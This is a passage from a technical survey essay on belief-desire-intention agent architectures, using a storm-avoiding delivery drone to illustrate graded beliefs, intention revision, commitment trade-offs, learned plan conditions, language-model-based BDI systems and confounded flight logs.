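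One can also give up closure under conjunction. *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (2014) argues that there is nothing paradoxical in giving a conjunction a lower probability than its parts. That seems right about probability, but without closure the drone can't test a compound condition by checking whether it believes each part. It needs the probability of the whole condition, and the threshold has already discarded the numbers needed to calculate it.

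### Keeping the numbers

Casali, Godo and Sierra, in *A graded BDI agent model to represent and reason about preferences*, keep a degree on every belief, desire and intention. Their agent has separate logical modules for the three attitudes, plus one for planning and one for communication, and *bridge rules* carry statements between them. A percept enters the belief module as a pair such as (*clear(leg1)*, 0.9). The bridge rule for intentions combines the desire degree $d$ for a goal, the cost $c$ of a plan and the probability $r$ that the plan achieves the goal:

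$$\text{intention degree} = h\big(r \cdot (u(d) - c)\big).$$

The function $u$ converts the desire into a benefit, and $h$ rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1. The agent then carries out the plan with the highest degree.

This handles the three legs because a plan is feasible only if the agent believes its precondition to at least a set degree, and the precondition can be the whole conjunction. Even if the drone knows nothing about how the weather on the legs is related, the laws of probability guarantee that its degree of belief in the conjunction is at least 0.7. The agent now applies the threshold when it chooses plans instead of when it adds each belief, and the threshold does less harm there.

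The formula is less suited to dangerous plans. Suppose arrival has a benefit of 10, the three-leg route has a cost of 1 and a success probability of 0.729, and a detour has a cost of 4 and a success probability of 0.95. If the set degree is low enough for both plans to be feasible, the three-leg route scores $0.729 \times 9$, or about 6.6, and the detour scores $0.95 \times 6$, or 5.7. The drone takes the riskier route because the formula counts a failed flight as zero. Casali and colleagues assume that plans do not fail, which is harmless enough in their application, a travel adviser. In their example, María wants mountains to degree 0.8 and rejects trips of more than 1,000 kilometres to degree 0.7.

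María can read each of these numbers and correct it. An intention degree of 0.6 is harder to interpret, because it could come from a likely small benefit or an unlikely large one. To see why it is 0.6, she has to check the desire, the cost and the probability behind it.

A Bayesian network also records how beliefs depend on one another. It is a graph of variables, each with a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. Agiollo and Omicini describe Lee and Son's agents, which use such a network to derive beliefs from percepts. In a later version, reinforcement learning also updates the beliefs after the agent observes the results of its plans.

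Adding a variable for a weather front, with probability 0.2, shows the benefit. If there is a front, each leg independently has a storm with probability 0.5; otherwise there are no storms. Each leg is still clear with probability 0.9, but the probability that all three are clear rises to $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5^3 = 0.825$. If the drone meets a storm on the first leg, it can infer that there is a front, and its confidence that the second leg is clear falls from 0.9 to 0.5. A belief base with three separate entries would still list the second leg as clear.

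A person can check each table in the network, which is an advantage over a neural network's weights. But the reason for doubting the second leg now depends on several tables at once and includes a front that the drone never observed. The network's arrows also don't necessarily represent causes.

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent's entire belief is a probability distribution $b$ over the states the world might be in. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the agent updates it by

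$$b'(s') \;\propto\; O(o \mid s', a)\sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s),$$

where $T$ gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another and $O$ the probabilities of each observation. For the ridge, the distribution starts at 0.2 for a storm. One alarm raises this to 0.69 and a second to 0.95, provided that the weather stays the same and the detector's errors are independent. A smudge on the lens would break the second assumption.

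A POMDP can also be used to decide whether to make another observation. With the earlier payoffs of 10 for the ridge, 5 for the valley and −100 for a crash, flying by the ridge after one picture without an alarm gives an average of 7.0. If the drone takes a second picture and goes by the valley if that picture raises an alarm, the average is 9.1. The second picture is therefore worth taking if the penalty for taking it is less than about 2. But a drone that has already added *clear(ridge)* to its belief base has no reason to look again.

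This precision takes a lot of computation, since ten legs give 1,024 combinations of storm and clear sky, and twenty give more than a million. Someone also has to supply or learn $T$ and $O$. The policy maps distributions to actions without separate goals or intentions, so the reason for choosing the valley is that its expected total over all possible futures was higher, which an operator cannot easily check.

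### When 0.9 does not mean nine in ten

All of these methods rely on the detector's confidence scores. A detector is *calibrated* if, for example, about 90 per cent of the pictures it gives a confidence of 0.9 show a clear sky. Agiollo and Omicini warn that neural networks can be unreliable or overconfident, and they suggest turning network outputs into beliefs with probabilistic logics or logics that tolerate contradictions, but neither kind of logic corrects a wrong score. If only 80 per cent of the legs rated 0.9 are clear, the probability that three independent legs are all clear is 0.512, but a graded agent will still calculate 0.729.

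Engineers can check calibration by grouping past predictions by probability and counting how many in each group came true, and can then rescale the outputs. But the calibration holds only under conditions like those in the test. In the ridge example, the probability of a storm after an alarm is 0.69 when storms are present 20 per cent of the time, but 0.9 in a season when they are present half the time. A network calibrated on the calmer season would still output 0.69 in the stormier one.

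Calibrated scores for single legs also do not determine the probability for a combination of legs. The drone with independent storms and the drone with the weather front both have perfectly calibrated scores of 0.9, but the first has a 0.729 chance of a clear route and the second has a 0.825 chance.

### Turning back at 0.84

So far the drone has formed its beliefs only once, but in flight it takes a new picture every few seconds. Suppose its confidence that the next leg is clear goes 0.86, 0.84, 0.86, 0.84, while the sky stays the same. With a threshold of 0.85, *clear(leg2)* enters the belief base at each 0.86 and leaves it at each 0.84. A naive agent that rechecks its plan's context condition in every cycle will repeatedly drop the plan and turn back, then readopt the plan and turn round again, until the battery runs out.

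The difference between 0.86 and 0.84 almost certainly means nothing. Telling apart detectors that are right 86 and 84 per cent of the time would take well over a thousand pictures.

The commitment strategies of the older logics do little to keep intentions stable when beliefs keep changing. A single-minded agent may drop an intention as soon as it loses the relevant belief. A graded agent has the same problem, because the ranking of two plans with nearly equal degrees can reverse with each new picture.

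A common engineering fix is to use two thresholds, as a thermostat does. The drone could add the belief at 0.85 and remove it only below 0.7. This stops the turning, but a confidence of 0.8 no longer determines whether the drone holds the belief. A person inspecting the drone also has to know whether the confidence rose to 0.8 or fell to it.

### Beliefs and intentions as a database

A more principled approach is to work out which changes in belief should affect an intention. In 2009 Yoav Shoham proposed treating this as a database management problem. A planner does the practical reasoning and sends its results to two databases, one for beliefs and one for intentions, which must stay consistent with each other. Thomas Icard, Eric Pacuit and Shoham formalized this idea in 2010. *AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions from a Database Perspective (Preliminary Version)* (2016) discusses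 shortcomings of earlier formal versions and sets out new rules. Van Zee, Doder and colleagues, including Icard and Pacuit, develop the approach in full in *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020).

An intention in this framework is an action with a time, such as "fly leg 2 at 14:00". *Strong beliefs* concern the world and the actions that are possible in it, whatever the agent plans to do. *Weak beliefs* follow from the agent's strong beliefs and intentions together. A drone that intends to fly to the clinic weakly believes that it will be there afterwards, so it can plan a delivery there. Likewise, the rescuer of Little Nell can weakly believe that she will be safe and still have a reason to save her.

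An agent that intends an action weakly believes that the action's effects will follow. It does not have to believe that the preconditions hold, but it must not believe that they fail. It treats them as assumptions, and can make them true or find out later whether they hold.

This stops the drone from turning back when its confidence falls to 0.84. The drone no longer believes that the leg is clear, but it does not yet believe that there is a storm, and only a belief in a storm would conflict with its intention. With a threshold of 0.85 for both beliefs, however, the drone comes to believe in a storm only when its confidence in a clear sky has fallen to 0.15. Until then it may fly on, which is reckless when there may be a thunderstorm, even though the same kind of assumption is reasonable for dinner guests who have not yet confirmed.

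When the drone does give up an intention, it may have to remove other entries too. Van Zee and colleagues illustrate this with Bobby, a household robot that intends to buy food and then cook. If Bobby learns that it has too little money, it drops the intention to buy food, then the weak belief that it will be able to cook, and then the intention to cook.

The rules for these changes extend the AGM theory of belief revision (named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson). The agent always adds new information to its belief database and gives up old beliefs only where it has to. A new intention also takes precedence over old ones, but the agent may not change its strong beliefs to make room for it. Van Zee and colleagues prove that a revision obeys their rules exactly when it amounts to ranking possible models by their closeness to the old ones and keeping the closest that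 fit the new information.

Consistency is a weak requirement. In the paper's example, an agent called Bobby intends to buy food at time 0 and cleaning equipment at time 2, but can afford only one of them. If Bobby could rob a bank at time 1, the two intentions would be compatible, and the database may then imply that Bobby will rob the bank. The framework needs norms or preferences from outside to exclude this.

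In *Postulates for revising BDI structures*, Grant, Kraus and colleagues (2010) propose a general framework for revising beliefs, desires and intentions together, whereas the database view leaves desires to the planner.

### Intentions that will probably fail

Van Zee and colleagues assume that every action has a fixed outcome. Motamed, Alechina and colleagues drop this assumption in *Revising Beliefs and Intentions in Stochastic Environments*. In their framework, beliefs and intentions are coherent at level $\theta$ if some model of the beliefs contains a policy that achieves the intentions with probability greater than $\theta$.

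In their example, Theo has five dollars and intends to see a band. A ticket costs five dollars, and if he goes to the ticket office, he will get one with a probability of at least 0.9. If he stays at home, the probability that the venue sends him a free ticket is at most 0.01. He then also decides to buy a five-dollar drink. At $\theta = 0$ the two intentions are coherent, because he could still get a free ticket. At $\theta = 0.05$ they are no longer coherent, and Theo gives up the concert because new intentions take precedence.

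The same test gives sensible results for the three-leg route. At $\theta = 0.85$, the drone can coherently intend to fly any one leg safely, but not any two, because the probability of flying two safely is 0.81. The framework avoids the problem with conjunctions because it tests all the intentions together against one probability model.

Using this in a drone raises two difficulties. First, the definition requires only *some* model of the beliefs, so if the drone has no belief about how likely a storm is, its intention passes the test by default. Second, $\theta$ is another threshold, so if the probability of success moves between 0.86 and 0.84, the intention is coherent with one picture and incoherent with the next. The rules require the agent to give up no more than necessary, but they don't account for what it loses by turning round.

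### How much commitment pays

Experiments can help determine how firmly an agent should hold on to its plans. In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) studied this in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid on which holes appear and disappear and an agent scores points by reaching them in time. They compared "bold" agents, which finished their current plan before reconsidering, with "cautious" ones, which reconsidered at every opportunity. Bold agents did well when the world changed slowly. When it changed fast, agents that reconsidered more often did better because they noticed sooner that a hole had disappeared or a better one had appeared. The results also depended on how much the agent knew and how reliably its actions worked.

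In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the study in a richer Tileworld, where the agent also had to refuel and could earn more by matching tiles to holes. The experiment had 14 levels of commitment and 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of 80,000 time steps for each combination. The most committed agents outscored the least committed at every rate, though the difference was not statistically significant at the slowest and fastest rates. Their advantage was small in slow worlds, grew as the world changed faster, and then shrank.

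Pollack explains the curve by weighing the time an agent spends considering new options against the opportunities it misses by ignoring them. In a slow world, few new options appear and the agent has time to consider them all, so ignoring them saves little. As the pace increases, the agent loses more by spending time thinking. Past a certain point, though, it completes so few tasks that each missed opportunity matters more.

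The results of the two studies conflict for the fastest worlds. Pollack's agents used a different form of commitment, in which they ignored options that conflicted with the current plan unless those options seemed important enough to trigger an override. They could therefore stay committed to a plan and still respond to important options, which may be why commitment never hurt their performance.

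Neither curve should be used to choose a setting for the drone. Commitment helps in Tileworld largely because the world changes while the agent is thinking. A trained policy may decide almost instantly, which weakens that reason for commitment. But changes in Tileworld are also real, so an agent can gain by reconsidering. When a score flickers between 0.86 and 0.84 under a constant sky, reconsidering gains nothing, and the case for commitment is stronger. The hard part is distinguishing this flicker from a real change in the weather, and for that the drone needs an estimate of how noisy its detector is.

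### When the detector itself changes

Suppose engineers retrain the detector while the drone is waiting at a halfway station. An hour ago, the old network gave leg 3 a confidence of 0.88. The new network gives it 0.62 from the same picture. The weather has not changed. The rules of belief revision take a new statement as their input, but here the function that turns pictures into beliefs has changed.

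It seems better to recompute the drone's beliefs from the stored pictures with the new network, and then test each standing intention against the result, than to keep every belief or drop every intention. The drone's own detector no longer supports some of the old beliefs, and dropping every intention would strand the ground crew. Motamed and colleagues use the same order, in which the agent revises its beliefs before its intentions. The drone has to keep the pictures and record which version of the network produced which belief. The engineers also have to recalibrate first, because 0.85 from the new network may not mean what 0.85 meant from the old one.

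Even then, an intention can pass a coherence test after the reason for it has gone. Suppose the drone chose the valley because the old network detected a storm over the ridge, but the new network classifies the ridge as clear in the same picture. The intention still passes because the valley is still flyable. Cohen and Levesque's extra condition for dropping an intention was meant for cases like this. An agent whose database stores only actions and times cannot apply that condition, because the database does not record why the planner chose the action.

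The problem has rarely arisen so far because few systems can keep learning while the agent runs. Agiollo and Omicini list eight systems with learned sensing, two of which can do so, and seven with learned belief revision, three of which can. They argue that learning during operation is crucial for good beliefs. If designers follow this advice, agents will be retrained routinely.

### Where researchers have put learned models

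Agiollo and Omicini based these counts on a survey of 98 papers. They ran four queries in five bibliographic search engines, looked at the first five pages of results for each, and followed up the references in earlier surveys. They then assigned each paper to the parts of the BDI cycle in which it used a learned model, so a paper could count more than once.

| Part of the cycle | Papers |
|---|---|
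| Sensing | 8 |
| Belief representation | 46 |
| Belief revision | 7 |
| Desire representation | 15 |
| Option generation | 0 |
| Intention representation | 17 |
| Intention filtering | 3 |
| Planning | 62 |

Of the 98 papers, 81 deal with belief representation, planning or both. Even the seven papers on belief revision mostly convert sensor outputs into beliefs rather than resolve conflicts between beliefs. Agiollo and Omicini suspect that the steps with few papers are those whose output designers need to verify, which is difficult with a black-box model.

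That explanation is plausible, but the counts are not enough to confirm it, and the search probably accounts for some of the imbalance. One of the four queries was for "BDI agent planning", and none mentioned belief revision, option generation or filtering. The survey also includes agents that their makers never described in BDI terms, as long as their parts can be mapped onto the cycle. Half of the papers use large language models, and an agent that uses one to generate a plan may discard unrealistic goals in the same step, which then counts as planning even though it includes some filtering. The boundaries between categories are loose enough that the survey's text mentions six works on desire representation, while its list has fifteen.

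Erduran's 2023 survey, *Machine Learning for Cognitive BDI Agents*, was stricter and included only work on BDI agents proper. Most of that work consisted of demonstrations with preliminary results. The narrower survey is probably more reliable on how much learning has entered BDI programming, while the broader one better shows which functions people now hand over to trained models.

The work of van Zee, Motamed and their colleagues on belief revision falls outside both surveys because it does not use learned models, so neither survey shows that the subject is neglected. A low count at a given step also does not show that learning would work badly there, since the survey counts papers and does not compare how well their agents perform, and for option generation there was no system to test.

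## Learning which plans to adopt

Programmers normally write a plan's context condition, the test for adopting it, before the agent has tried the plan. Suppose the drone's ridge plan requires only that there is no storm, although strong wind also brings drones down. The drone will set off in strong wind, fail, and do the same the next day, because the BDI cycle has no step that changes a plan's context condition in response to its outcome. Learning can change the context condition, and it can also supply the steps of a plan or, with a language model, the whole plan.

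### When a good plan fails for a bad reason

Singh, Sardina, Padgham and Airiau (2010), in *Learning Context Conditions for BDI Plan Selection*, give each plan a decision tree. The tree sorts situations by a series of tests, such as whether the wind is strong and then whether the battery is low, and each end point predicts how likely the plan is to succeed there. The agent uses the trees in four steps:

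1. It collects the plans that could achieve its current goal.
2. It runs the current state of the world through each plan's tree to get a predicted chance of success.
3. It picks a plan at random, favouring those with higher predictions.
4. It records the state and whether the plan succeeded, and updates the tree.

The randomness in step 3 gives another chance to a plan that failed early through bad luck.

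Step 4 is hard because a plan can contain subgoals, each with several plans of its own. Suppose the valley plan lets the drone choose among three heights to fly at and three directions to land from, and only one combination works in today's weather. An untrained drone chooses at random, so the valley plan succeeds one time in nine even though it is the right plan. If the ridge plan has no subgoals and succeeds 30 per cent of the time, the trees will soon predict a higher chance of success for it. A drone that picks plans in proportion to these predictions then takes the valley only 27 per cent of the time, and gets little practice at the choices that would make the valley plan work.

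The 2010 paper compares two extreme strategies in simulations with artificial hierarchies of goals and plans. Under the aggressive strategy, the agent records a failure for every plan above the failed step. Under the bottom-up strategy, it records a failure for a plan only once the choices beneath that plan have settled. Each strategy did better in some hierarchies. The aggressive strategy rules out hopeless plans quickly, but it can lead the agent to reject a good plan whose lower choices it hasn't yet practised. The bottom-up strategy avoids this mistake, but the agent keeps trying a hopeless plan until it has learned everything beneath it.

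A compromise is to record every failure but give less weight to predictions based on little experience. If $p$ is the tree's prediction and $c$ is the share of the ways of carrying out the plan that the agent has tried in this state, the plan's weight is

$$0.5 + c\,(p - 0.5).$$

If the drone has tried three of the nine valley combinations and all three failed, $p$ is 0 and $c$ is 1/3, so the valley plan's weight is about 0.33. This is still slightly higher than the 0.30 weight of the ridge plan, which the drone has fully explored.

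$c$ becomes hard to track in large plan libraries, since ten two-way choices beneath a plan already give 1,024 ways of carrying it out. In *Integrating Learning into a BDI Agent for Environments with Changing Dynamics*, Singh, Sardina and colleagues replace $c$ with a measure of confidence that works better in complex libraries. The agent can also lose confidence in what it has learned when the environment changes, and then learn again. They demonstrate this on an energy management controller, where a bad choice presumably does less damage than a crash. A drone that picks plans at random will sometimes take one it expects to fail, so it should do most of this learning in a simulator.

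### A learned condition that a programmer can read

*Jason Intentional Learning*, by González-Alarcón, Grimaldo and Guerra-Hernández, sets out the rules that JILDT, a library for the BDI programming language Jason, uses to turn experience into a new context condition. The programmer marks some plans as learnable. Each time the agent completes or fails one of them, it stores the plan's name, its own beliefs and the outcome as an example. A failure also suspends the intention and starts TILDE, an algorithm that builds a logical decision tree from the stored examples.

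TILDE looks for the test that best separates successes from failures. Suppose the drone has flown the ridge plan 20 times, with 12 successes and 8 failures. The uncertainty about the outcome, measured as entropy, is 0.97 bits. In nine of the flights the drone believed that the wind was strong, and eight of those failed. The other eleven all succeeded. Testing for strong wind therefore reduces the uncertainty by

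$$0.97 - \tfrac{9}{20}\times 0.50 - \tfrac{11}{20}\times 0 \approx 0.74 \text{ bits}.$$

TILDE also corrects for how finely a test divides the examples, but the correction changes little here. If the tree stops at this test, the agent rewrites the plan with the context condition *not wind(strong)*. Tests can contain variables, so a rule such as "no leg of the route has strong wind" also applies to legs the drone has never flown.

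A programmer can read this condition, correct it or delete it, and the drone will act accordingly. The JILDT agent never takes the ridge in strong wind, whereas the agent with probability trees still would now and then. But a yes-or-no condition does not distinguish a plan that works 95 per cent of the time from one that works 60 per cent of the time. A mistaken condition is also hard to unlearn, because the agent stores examples only from plans it carries out. Once it stops flying in strong wind, it collects no evidence that strong wind might be harmless. It also rejects a learned condition that is merely more general than the old one, because it started learning after a failure and does not count a looser condition as something learned.

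The rules also affect safety, because the learned condition replaces the old one instead of being added to it. If the drone believed *clear(ridge)* on all 20 flights, that belief cannot separate the successes from the failures, so the tree will leave it out. The new condition would then rule out flights in strong wind but allow them in storms. Designers could avoid this by keeping hand-written safety conditions outside the part that the agent may relearn. González-Alarcón and colleagues describe only how the learning works and refer to an earlier paper for a demonstration that it improves performance.

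### Learning the steps of a plan

In *From Programming Agents to Educating Agents*, Bosello and Ricci let a Jason agent learn what to do inside a plan. They distinguish *hard* plans, whose steps a programmer writes, from *soft* plans, whose steps the agent learns by reinforcement learning. For a soft plan, the programmer specifies which beliefs the learner may use, which actions it may take, the reward for each situation, and when an attempt ends. In their example, an agent on a grid knows its position, can move in four directions, and gets a reward of 10 at the finish line and −1 everywhere else.

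The agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of how much reward will follow from taking action $a$ in state $s$. With an algorithm called SARSA, it corrects this estimate after each step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big].$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action, $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction and $\gamma$ sets the weight of later rewards. If $\alpha$ is 0.5 and all estimates start at 0, the first move across the finish line raises the estimate for that move to 5, and repeating the move raises it to 7.5. This in turn raises the estimates for moves one cell further back, and so on back to the start.

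A soft plan becomes an intention like any other. The agent follows the learned behaviour until the attempt ends, the intention succeeds or success becomes impossible. The learner can choose only actions whose own context conditions hold, so a drone with a hand-written ban on flying into storms would obey it while learning everything else. A programmer can read the goal, the rewards and the permitted actions, but the steps exist only as numerical estimates. Bosello and Ricci describe the learner and the BDI program as black boxes to each other, which makes it easy to swap the learning algorithm but does not help explain why the drone turned left. Their scheme covers only goals that an agent can finish, not ongoing ones such as keeping the battery above 20 per cent.

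An earlier system, BDI-FALCON, produces plans that are easier to read. When no existing plan fits, a neural network suggests actions one after another. If the sequence succeeds, the agent stores it as a new plan with a starting state, a goal state and a list of actions. The agent then adjusts its confidence in the plan with each use.

Ricci (2022), in *Go to the Children*, has a more basic objection to both hard and soft plans, which is that agents follow scripts or adjust their behaviour to rewards without learning why the script works or why the reward came. Ricci proposes building causal learning into the architecture alongside beliefs, goals and intentions, but does not present a working system.

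### Language models that write plans or judge their conditions

The agents described so far mostly choose among plans that a programmer has put in their library. *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents* (2025) extends AgentSpeak(L), the language that Jason implements, so that an agent can get new plans from a language model. It also assesses the quality of the plans that such models produce.

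Ichida, Meneguzzi and Cardoso (2024), in *BDI Agents in Natural Language Environments*, use a language model for a narrower task. In their architecture, NatBDI, people write the plans in structured English and the beliefs are English sentences too. A plan for fetching a metal pot might require that the agent is in the kitchen and sees a closed cupboard. The belief base might contain "this room is called the kitchen", which no simple comparison of words would match to the first condition. A language model trained to recognise when one sentence implies another therefore compares every belief with every condition. For beliefs $B$ and conditions $C$, the plan is applicable if

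$$\bigwedge_{c \in C}\ \bigvee_{b \in B}\ \mathrm{implies}(b, c),$$

that is, if each condition follows from at least one belief. When the model finds that a belief neither implies nor contradicts a condition, NatBDI counts this as a no, so a drone that knew nothing about the ridge would not adopt a plan that requires a clear sky there.

The formula misses conditions that follow only from several beliefs together. Also, a single wrong "yes" is enough to satisfy a condition, so the formula is more likely to accept a false condition as the belief base grows. If the model wrongly accepted 1 per cent of pairs, independently, a belief base of twenty sentences would satisfy a false condition about 18 per cent of the time.

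If no plan is applicable or a plan fails, a policy trained by reinforcement learning chooses actions one at a time, for at most 50 turns. Ichida and colleagues tested this combination in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of elementary-school science. One task was to find a non-living thing and put it in a container (75 variations), and the other was to melt a substance (9 variations).

| Task | Plans in the library | Total score | Earned by plans | Earned by the trained policy |
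|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | 0 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.66 |
| Find | 15 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Find | 30 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Melt | 0 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Melt | 7 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Melt | 13 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.00 |

The plans clearly helped, but the comparison favors them. Ichida and colleagues based the plans on solutions supplied by the makers of ScienceWorld and used a search program to find nearly optimal routes between rooms, while the trained policy had to learn from 242 practice episodes for the first task and 457 for the second. The policy's score of 0.66 on the first task is less impressive than it looks, because just picking up a non-living thing earns 0.5. In some variations of the melting task, the stove was broken and the agent needed a fallback that could improvise, but the trained policy could not.

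In a second experiment, Ichida and colleagues kept the full plan library and changed only the language model that judges whether the agent's beliefs satisfy a plan's conditions. The three models had 22, 110 and 355 million parameters, and were right 82.2, 84.6 and 90.8 per cent of the time on a standard test of whether one sentence implies another. Their scores on the melting task were 0.23, 0.33 and 0.67. The modest gain in accuracy from the second model to the third doubled the score, because one wrong judgement early in a long plan keeps the agent from reaching any of the later subgoals. These are small models, and larger ones might make far fewer mistakes. But when the model misjudges a condition, the agent's beliefs and plan can both be readable and still not show why the model took the beliefs to satisfy it.

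### A question mistaken for a report

*Let Me Talk to You!*, by Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, presents ChatBDI, which uses a language model to translate between people and Jason agents. The agents still choose their own plans, and ChatBDI is designed to work with existing programs without changes to their source code. Jason agents exchange formal messages, each with a speech act and content. A *tell* message gives the receiver a new belief, an *achieve* message gives it a new goal, and an *askOne* message requests an answer.

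ChatBDI first sends every agent extra plans for reporting its vocabulary and for replying when it cannot handle a message. When a person types a sentence, ChatBDI converts the sentence and the agent's vocabulary into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together when meanings are similar. It picks the closest expression in the vocabulary, or tells the person that it did not understand if nothing is close enough. The language model identifies the speech act and adapts the chosen expression to the sentence.

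The threshold protects against unfamiliar subjects but not against mistaking one speech act for another. Suppose someone asks the drone, "Is there a storm over the ridge?" The question closely matches the expression *storm(ridge)*. If the model takes it for a report, the drone acquires a false belief and flies by the valley, even though its own rules work correctly. Gatti and colleagues acknowledge that such errors can occur with incoming messages, and that with outgoing messages the model may distort what the agent meant, with "no control guarantee". They based this assessment on experience, not measurements.

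### Giving a language model the vocabulary of BDI

Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues (2025), in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency*, put the BDI concepts into the prompt. Their ontology, a formal vocabulary of types and relations, has 22 types, including beliefs, desires, intentions and plans. Its relations include a belief motivating a desire and an intention fulfilling a desire.

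Zuppiroli and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o 13 test cases based on everyday to-do lists, once with the ontology in the prompt and once without. Nine cases tested whether the model detected contradictions. In two of them, it found a contradiction only when given the ontology, and in the other seven the ontology made no difference. In one example, the model flagged checking into a hotel while at home with either prompt, but flagged buying water filters at work only with the ontology. The second objection is doubtful, since people can order water filters from their desks. The other four cases tested whether the model could describe an agent's reasoning in the ontology's terms. Zuppiroli and colleagues call the experiment a proof of feasibility and note that it does not separate the effect of the ontology from that of the prompt's wording.

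One of the descriptions shows why a formal record needs checking. A banking app reports that Ghadeh has requested 250 dollars, and the model records a belief about the request, a desire to pay and an intention to pay. In this record, a mental process generates the intention and the intention triggers that same process, so the intention helps cause its own formation. The ontology allows this, and by design it also allows conflicting intentions. The model only describes an agent here, and no action depends on the description. In a second application, Zuppiroli and colleagues connect the ontology to SEMAS, a rule-based platform that turns such records into beliefs and carries out a rule's actions when its conditions hold, so deleting a belief can change what the agent does.

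### The model proposes, the rules adopt

Nowaczyk (2025) argues in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* that generative models may propose beliefs and draft plans, but explicit rules should decide which proposals to adopt, monitor their execution and determine when to reconsider them. In one example, an agent managing a fleet of electric vehicles receives a warning that one is overheating. A generative model suggests a cause and a series of actions. Other components check each action against a list of permitted commands and simulate the result. If the predicted risk is above a set limit, the agent reduces the vehicle's power, a step it can later undo. If any check fails, the agent does nothing and calls a person.

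Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, express the same division in two equations:

$$p_t = \mathrm{LLM}(w_t, i_t, q_t), \qquad a_t = G(x_t, p_t).$$

The language model receives the current working information $w_t$, the active intention $i_t$ and any failure the agent is recovering from, $q_t$, and outputs a proposal $p_t$. A separate governor $G$ then selects an authorised action $a_t$ based on the proposal and the agent's full state $x_t$. Suppose the drone intends to take the valley route and the model proposes the ridge. If no condition for reconsidering has arisen, the governor rejects the proposal, so the ground crew can keep waiting in the valley.

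If the governor works correctly and every action has to pass through it, the agent cannot take an action that the rules forbid, whatever the model proposes. Under the same conditions, the agent keeps its intention for as long as the rules require, even if the model would propose something different each time it runs.

The governor's protection is only as reliable as the beliefs it checks. If the model proposes both the ridge plan and the belief *clear(ridge)*, a rule that requires *clear(ridge)* only checks the model's plan against the model's own belief. The rule is useful if the belief has to come from a separate detector. NatBDI has a similar problem, because its beliefs come from the environment but a language model determines whether they satisfy the rule.

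The governor also cannot adopt a safe third route that the model never generates. Its log can record why the rules permitted the valley plan, but it doesn't record why the model generated that plan, which will matter when both routes pass the checks but one is much better.

Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, give a further reason to store beliefs outside the model. A fact added to a knowledge base stays there until someone removes it. A language model can use a fact in its prompt for the current conversation, but changing what is stored in its weights requires expensive retraining. An agent can work around this by putting its current beliefs into every prompt, but the model's proposals may still not depend on them.

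### How much of BDI has reached language agents

Fan and Lan compared ten older designs for intelligent agents, including BDI, with eight general software frameworks for language agents and 42 more specialised systems. They covered work available by 26 July 2026. They rated how deeply the newer systems had adopted each mechanism from the older designs, using a scale from D0, a mere resemblance, to D4. At D2, a system stores the relevant information, such as a record of its intention. At D3, that information controls what the system does. At D4, experience also changes how that control works.

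Every BDI mechanism they found in the specialised systems reached D3:

| System | Relation to BDI | What it carries over | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid and self-aware BDI–LLM agents | Explicitly based on it | Beliefs, goals, intentions and plans that control execution | Rules for reconsidering that work across domains |
| Cognitive Control Architecture | Similar structure | A graph of intended actions, with intervention when the agent deviates | Uses outside security, and a full set of rules for keeping and dropping intentions |
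| Devil's Advocate | Similar function | Revising a plan or backtracking after reflection | A lasting intention that the agent must consult |

None of them combined rules for continuing, reconsidering, delegating, suspending and abandoning an intention in a form that other systems could reuse. A drone that logs *storm(ridge)* moves from D2 to D3 when it also consults that record. Mechanisms from six of the ten older designs reached D4 in at least one modern system, but BDI's did not. JILDT, a library that predates language agents, seems to meet the definition of D4, since a failed plan changes the condition for adopting it next time. None of the BDI-like language agents in the review do this.

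The ratings are provisional because one person assigned them and a second had yet to repeat the process. Each rating describes how a mechanism works in the most advanced example found, not typical practice or whether the mechanism helps. Fan and Lan point to studies of two opposite failures in language agents, which may drift from their goal or settle too early on a wrong approach. A lasting intention could reduce drift but make agents more likely to stay with a wrong approach. Fan and Lan propose to test this by adding an explicit intention record, with stated conditions for reconsidering, while keeping the model, prompt, tools and budget the same. The idea would fail if agents kept outdated goals, repeatedly switched back and forth, stopped too soon, or changed their methods needlessly. The Tileworld experiments varied commitment in a similarly controlled way, but with agents that had no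 language model.

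## Learning the causal model from data

JILDT rewrites a plan's context condition from a record of when the plan worked. Such a record shows how often success followed the plan. This can be very different from how often success would follow if the agent always used the plan, when whoever chose the plans had good reasons for choosing them.

### Why the logs overrate the ridge

Suppose the drone inherits the logs of human pilots who flew the same two routes. The sky over the ridge is clear on 70 per cent of days. The pilots took the ridge on 90 per cent of clear days and 10 per cent of stormy ones. A ridge flight succeeds 98 per cent of the time in clear weather and 40 per cent of the time in a storm. Over 1,000 days, this gives:

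| Weather | Days | Ridge flights in the logs | Successes in the logs | Successes if every flight took the ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 700 | 630 | 617 | 686 |
| Stormy | 300 | 30 | 12 | 120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 660 | 629 | 806 |

In the logs, 629 of 660 ridge flights succeeded, or about 95 per cent. If the drone always took the ridge, it would succeed on 806 days out of 1,000, or about 81 per cent. The logged rate is higher because the pilots mostly flew by the ridge in good weather, not because the logs contain errors. The weather is a *confounder*, meaning that it affects both the choice of route and whether the flight succeeds.

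If flights through the valley succeed 90 per cent of the time in any weather, a drone that compared the two success rates would choose the ridge and succeed less often than if it always took the valley. It would succeed about 96 per cent of the time if it took the ridge on clear days and the valley on stormy ones.

### What observation, intervention and assumptions can identify

If the logs record the weather, the drone can correct the figure without flying. It works out the success rate for each kind of weather and weights it by how common that weather is, not by how often the pilots flew in it:

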